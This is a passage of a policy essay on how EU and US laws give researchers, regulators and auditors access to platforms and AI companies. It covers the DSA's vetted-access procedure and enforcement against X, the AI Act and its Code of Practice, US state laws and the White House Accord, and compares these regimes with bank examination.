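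A delegated act, which fills in the details of an EU law, set out the procedure for vetted access in July 2025. On 28 October, the day the application portal opened, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied for data from TikTok. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes what happened.

The team wanted to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. It asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably return, and for material that outsiders never see, such as posts users had reported and moderators' internal guidelines.

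The researchers applied through the Dutch regulator, but TikTok's EU base is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had to make the decision, and the Dutch regulator could give only a non-binding opinion. On 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the Irish regulator refused the application because it failed five of the seven criteria. The team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, partly because it had sent documents in the wrong language. It had also said too little about its independence from commercial interests, its data security, why it needed the data, and what it would publish.

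TikTok had no part in this refusal, as far as the researchers' account shows. They blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application, and say that applicants need help from their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. That would make it hard for a small non-profit group to apply.

### What the platform can still influence

If the regulator had approved the application, TikTok would have had several chances to affect what the researchers received:

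1. **Deciding what to ask for.** Researchers rely partly on the platform's own catalogue of its data, and may not know what it leaves out. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the law never defines "data". Platforms tend to read the word narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymous totals.
2. **Challenging the order.** The regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. According to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a platform that thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing may have to appeal in Ireland at this point.
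3. **Asking for changes.** The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide.
4. **Mediation.** If the platform still disagrees, it can ask for mediation.
5. **Handing over the data.** The regulator sets the conditions of access, but the platform extracts the data and may also negotiate an agreement with the university.
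6. **Reporting a breach.** The regulator can end access if researchers no longer meet the conditions, and the platform can send it evidence that they don't.

The regulator makes the final decision on most of these points, which is a large improvement on a company's research portal. The platform's greatest remaining influence comes when it extracts the data. Suppose the regulator had ordered TikTok to provide every reported video from Romania in November 2024. If TikTok's staff used a faulty filter and sent only 80% of them, the researchers would have no list to check against, because only TikTok knows which videos users reported. Researchers can scrape public posts to check the API, but they can't scrape private records, which are the most valuable data.

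The procedure also takes about 20 weeks (80 working days plus the two 15-day periods), not counting any mediation or appeal. That is acceptable for a study of a past election, but too long for one that has to start during a campaign.

National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission wrote that regulators were assessing them, but gave no count of approvals or refusals. In a note published on Mondaq in June, Matheson still expected the Irish regulator to issue its first reasoned request soon. By then, more than seven months after the portal opened, the best-documented outcome was a refusal.

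There is demand for access under the new system. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* reports that 116 researchers answered its survey about the system in 2025. But much of the work falls on Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered by these rules, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

### X, Meta and TikTok

The duty to open public data has produced more enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute €40 million of this to violations involving researcher access. The Commission found that X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed their applications badly, limited how much data they could get and for how long, and prohibited them in its terms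 from collecting data independently.

Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the decision also bars other platforms from using prices to restrict access, turning researchers away because of their affiliation or location, or banning scraping by contract. X's argument that its data was confidential was hard to believe because anyone could buy equivalent access for $5,000 a month.

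The Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures on 16 July 2026. X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that do not forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and must then submit an independent audit of the changes. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) records that the board of national regulators considered the audit arrangements, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission still accepted the plan, and clarified several points for X.

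The scraping promise matters because scraping gives researchers a second source of data. But Bekavac and Palmieri note that the promise removes only the contractual ban, so X could still block scrapers by technical means. The promise also concerns public data, and doesn't obviously protect a sock-puppet auditor who opens accounts under invented names.

X's auditor could pass a research API that returns half of what users see if the auditor checks only that X has an application form, charges no fee and has changed its terms. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare the API's data with users' feeds instead, as Bekavac's study of Instagram and TikTok did.

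The cases against Meta and TikTok have moved more slowly. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* explains that in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. A preliminary finding carries no fine, and the company can reply or offer commitments. Meta's commitments became binding on 30 November 2026, but the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes only measures on reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions. More than a year later, the findings on researcher access still appear to be preliminary for both companies.

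The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, nearly 14 times the part of X's fine that concerned researchers. The companies and breaches differ, so the comparison is rough, but a large platform might decide it can afford to be fined for restricting researchers.

Researchers can also go to court themselves. Tech Policy Press reported in March 2026 that researchers had won a legal fight over access to X's data. Peers cautions that EU case law has not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act against the largest platforms.

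### Auditors that platforms hire

Article 37 gives audit firms a legal right of access to the platform's data and premises, which most outside auditors lack. The platform must answer their questions and must not interfere. To protect the auditor's independence, the Act forbids fees that depend on the result, bars firms that sold the platform other services in the previous year, and stops a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

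Under these rules, the platform still chooses its auditor. An auditor can criticise its client and keep the job. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and rejected its argument that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites. But Bekavac and Palmieri report that X switched auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round of audits.

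X may have had other reasons to switch. Still, every other audit firm can see what happened, and one that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove that incentive by assigning auditors to platforms, even if the platforms continued to pay.

Bekavac and Palmieri also complain that most of these auditors check procedures and rarely test outcomes. Scott and Jahangir similarly say that the published reports don't establish whether the companies are keeping users safe.

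### What EU law requires for AI models

In August 2026 the Commission made ChatGPT subject to the strictest duties in the Digital Services Act. It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI services, according to a conference talk summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December as the deadline for compliance. Researchers will then be able to apply for data about ChatGPT as they do for TikTok, and OpenAI will have to pay for a yearly audit. But Article 40 was written for platforms, and will probably be more useful for studying what ChatGPT tells its users than for examining the model's weights.

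Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models themselves, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can do so when a company's documents leave its compliance in doubt, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

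The company must give access, but only to the Commission and the experts it appoints. University researchers have no right to apply for it. When the Commission requests access, it must give reasons and a deadline, so the company knows an evaluation is coming and can recognise the evaluator's queries.

Hiring software falls under a different part of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. Under powers from EU product-safety law, national authorities can inspect these systems without notice and obtain samples under a cover identity. An official could pose as a customer of the hiring company, submit the 400 applications from the earlier example, and compare the results with the company's documents. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

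The AI Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified outside evaluators test a new model for systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a serious search for evaluators. After release, signatories must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safety restrictions. The company chooses these evaluators but must publish its selection criteria.

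The Code also contains a limited safe harbor, in which signatories promise no legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided they follow rules on user data, public safety and disclosure. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, whereas Anthropic's bug bounty policy sets no limit. But the Code's protection covers evaluators the company has admitted, so an undercover auditor with a paid account would have difficulty claiming it.

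### State laws, a Senate bill and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives outsiders another possible source of evidence.

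New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. It sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which examines banks, but doesn't give the office a bank examiner's powers over AI models.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would make developers of advanced AI take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The department could ask for code, training data and model weights, and a developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill also calls for blind evaluations where feasible. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if Congress did not pass it by early January 2027.

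The Trump administration has chosen voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They agreed to adopt internal controls and have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work. A committee of each company's board would review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", and that its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

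The accord had no dates at first. In early December the White House announced that each company would hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Under these deadlines, a company will hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to check. The company also writes those standards itself, so an auditor could truthfully report that the company met a very weak standard.

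| Measure | Must the company give access? | Who selects the auditor? | Unannounced testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA vetted access | Yes, when the regulator orders it | The regulator approves applicants | No |
| DSA public data | Yes | The platform screens applicants | Contracts can't ban scraping of public data |
| DSA yearly audit | Yes | The platform | Not required |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, when the Commission asks | The Commission | No, the request gives notice |
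| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | The national authority | Yes, even under a cover identity |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the company signed | The company | Not required |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | The company, if it uses one | Not required |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | The Department of Energy | Blind evaluations where feasible |
| White House Accord | It doesn't specify any | The company | Not required |

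### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic's comparison of METR's team to bank examiners fits their daily work, but their legal positions are very different.

A bank can't choose its federal examiners or decline their requests. The law lets them examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They must do a full examination at least once a year, or every 18 months for some smaller banks. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. If examiners find a serious problem, their agency can order the bank to fix it, whereas METR can only publish its opinion, which Anthropic redacts first.

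Examiners also face stricter rules about going to work for the banks they examine. A senior examiner who has been responsible for a particular bank has to wait a year before taking a job there. METR handled a similar conflict by disclosing it and using a second reviewer.

METR publishes reports on its findings, whereas bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, and a bank may not publish its own rating. A law that copied bank examination exactly could therefore give the state much better information about AI companies while the public learned less than it does now.

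Legal powers don't guarantee action either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The examiners had seen many of the bank's weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

### Cost, leaks and political pressure

Compulsory access is expensive for everyone involved. Platforms have to extract and document data, universities need lawyers, and regulators must read every application. The EU and California reduce the burden by limiting these duties to large companies. X could hardly argue that access would cost too much, since it already sold similar data. Researchers' costs are harder to address, especially in AI, because ordering a company to admit evaluators doesn't fund the computing power they need.

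The risk of leaks is also serious. Vetted researchers may see reported posts or private behaviour, and that data could reach people who would misuse it, as it did with Cambridge Analytica. Goanta and Iamnitchi, despite their refusal, accept that such data needs strict safeguards. A secure computing environment reduces the risk but makes the results harder to check. A regulator could allow a second team into the same environment to repeat the analysis.

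Political pressure is the most difficult objection. A government that decides who may study a platform can favour friendly researchers, and one that sends inspectors into AI companies can use them against a company it dislikes. People with bad intentions may also pass the vetting. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* questions whether regulators have sufficient means to reject problematic applications. Applicants must show that they are independent of commercial interests, but their political ties come to light mainly through the funding they must disclose.

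Foreign governments can also put pressure on researchers. In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of trying to make American platforms censor opinions. One was Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued. Ahmed was already a permanent US resident, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

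Leaving access to companies would not have prevented this, since the US government didn't need an access law to act. The usual remedies for the risk that access laws themselves create are independent regulators, written reasons and a right of appeal. The DSA has some of each, because a national authority decides on applications and a court can review the decision. The White House Accord has none of them, and the director of national intelligence, whom the president can dismiss at will, chairs the task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines with the companies.
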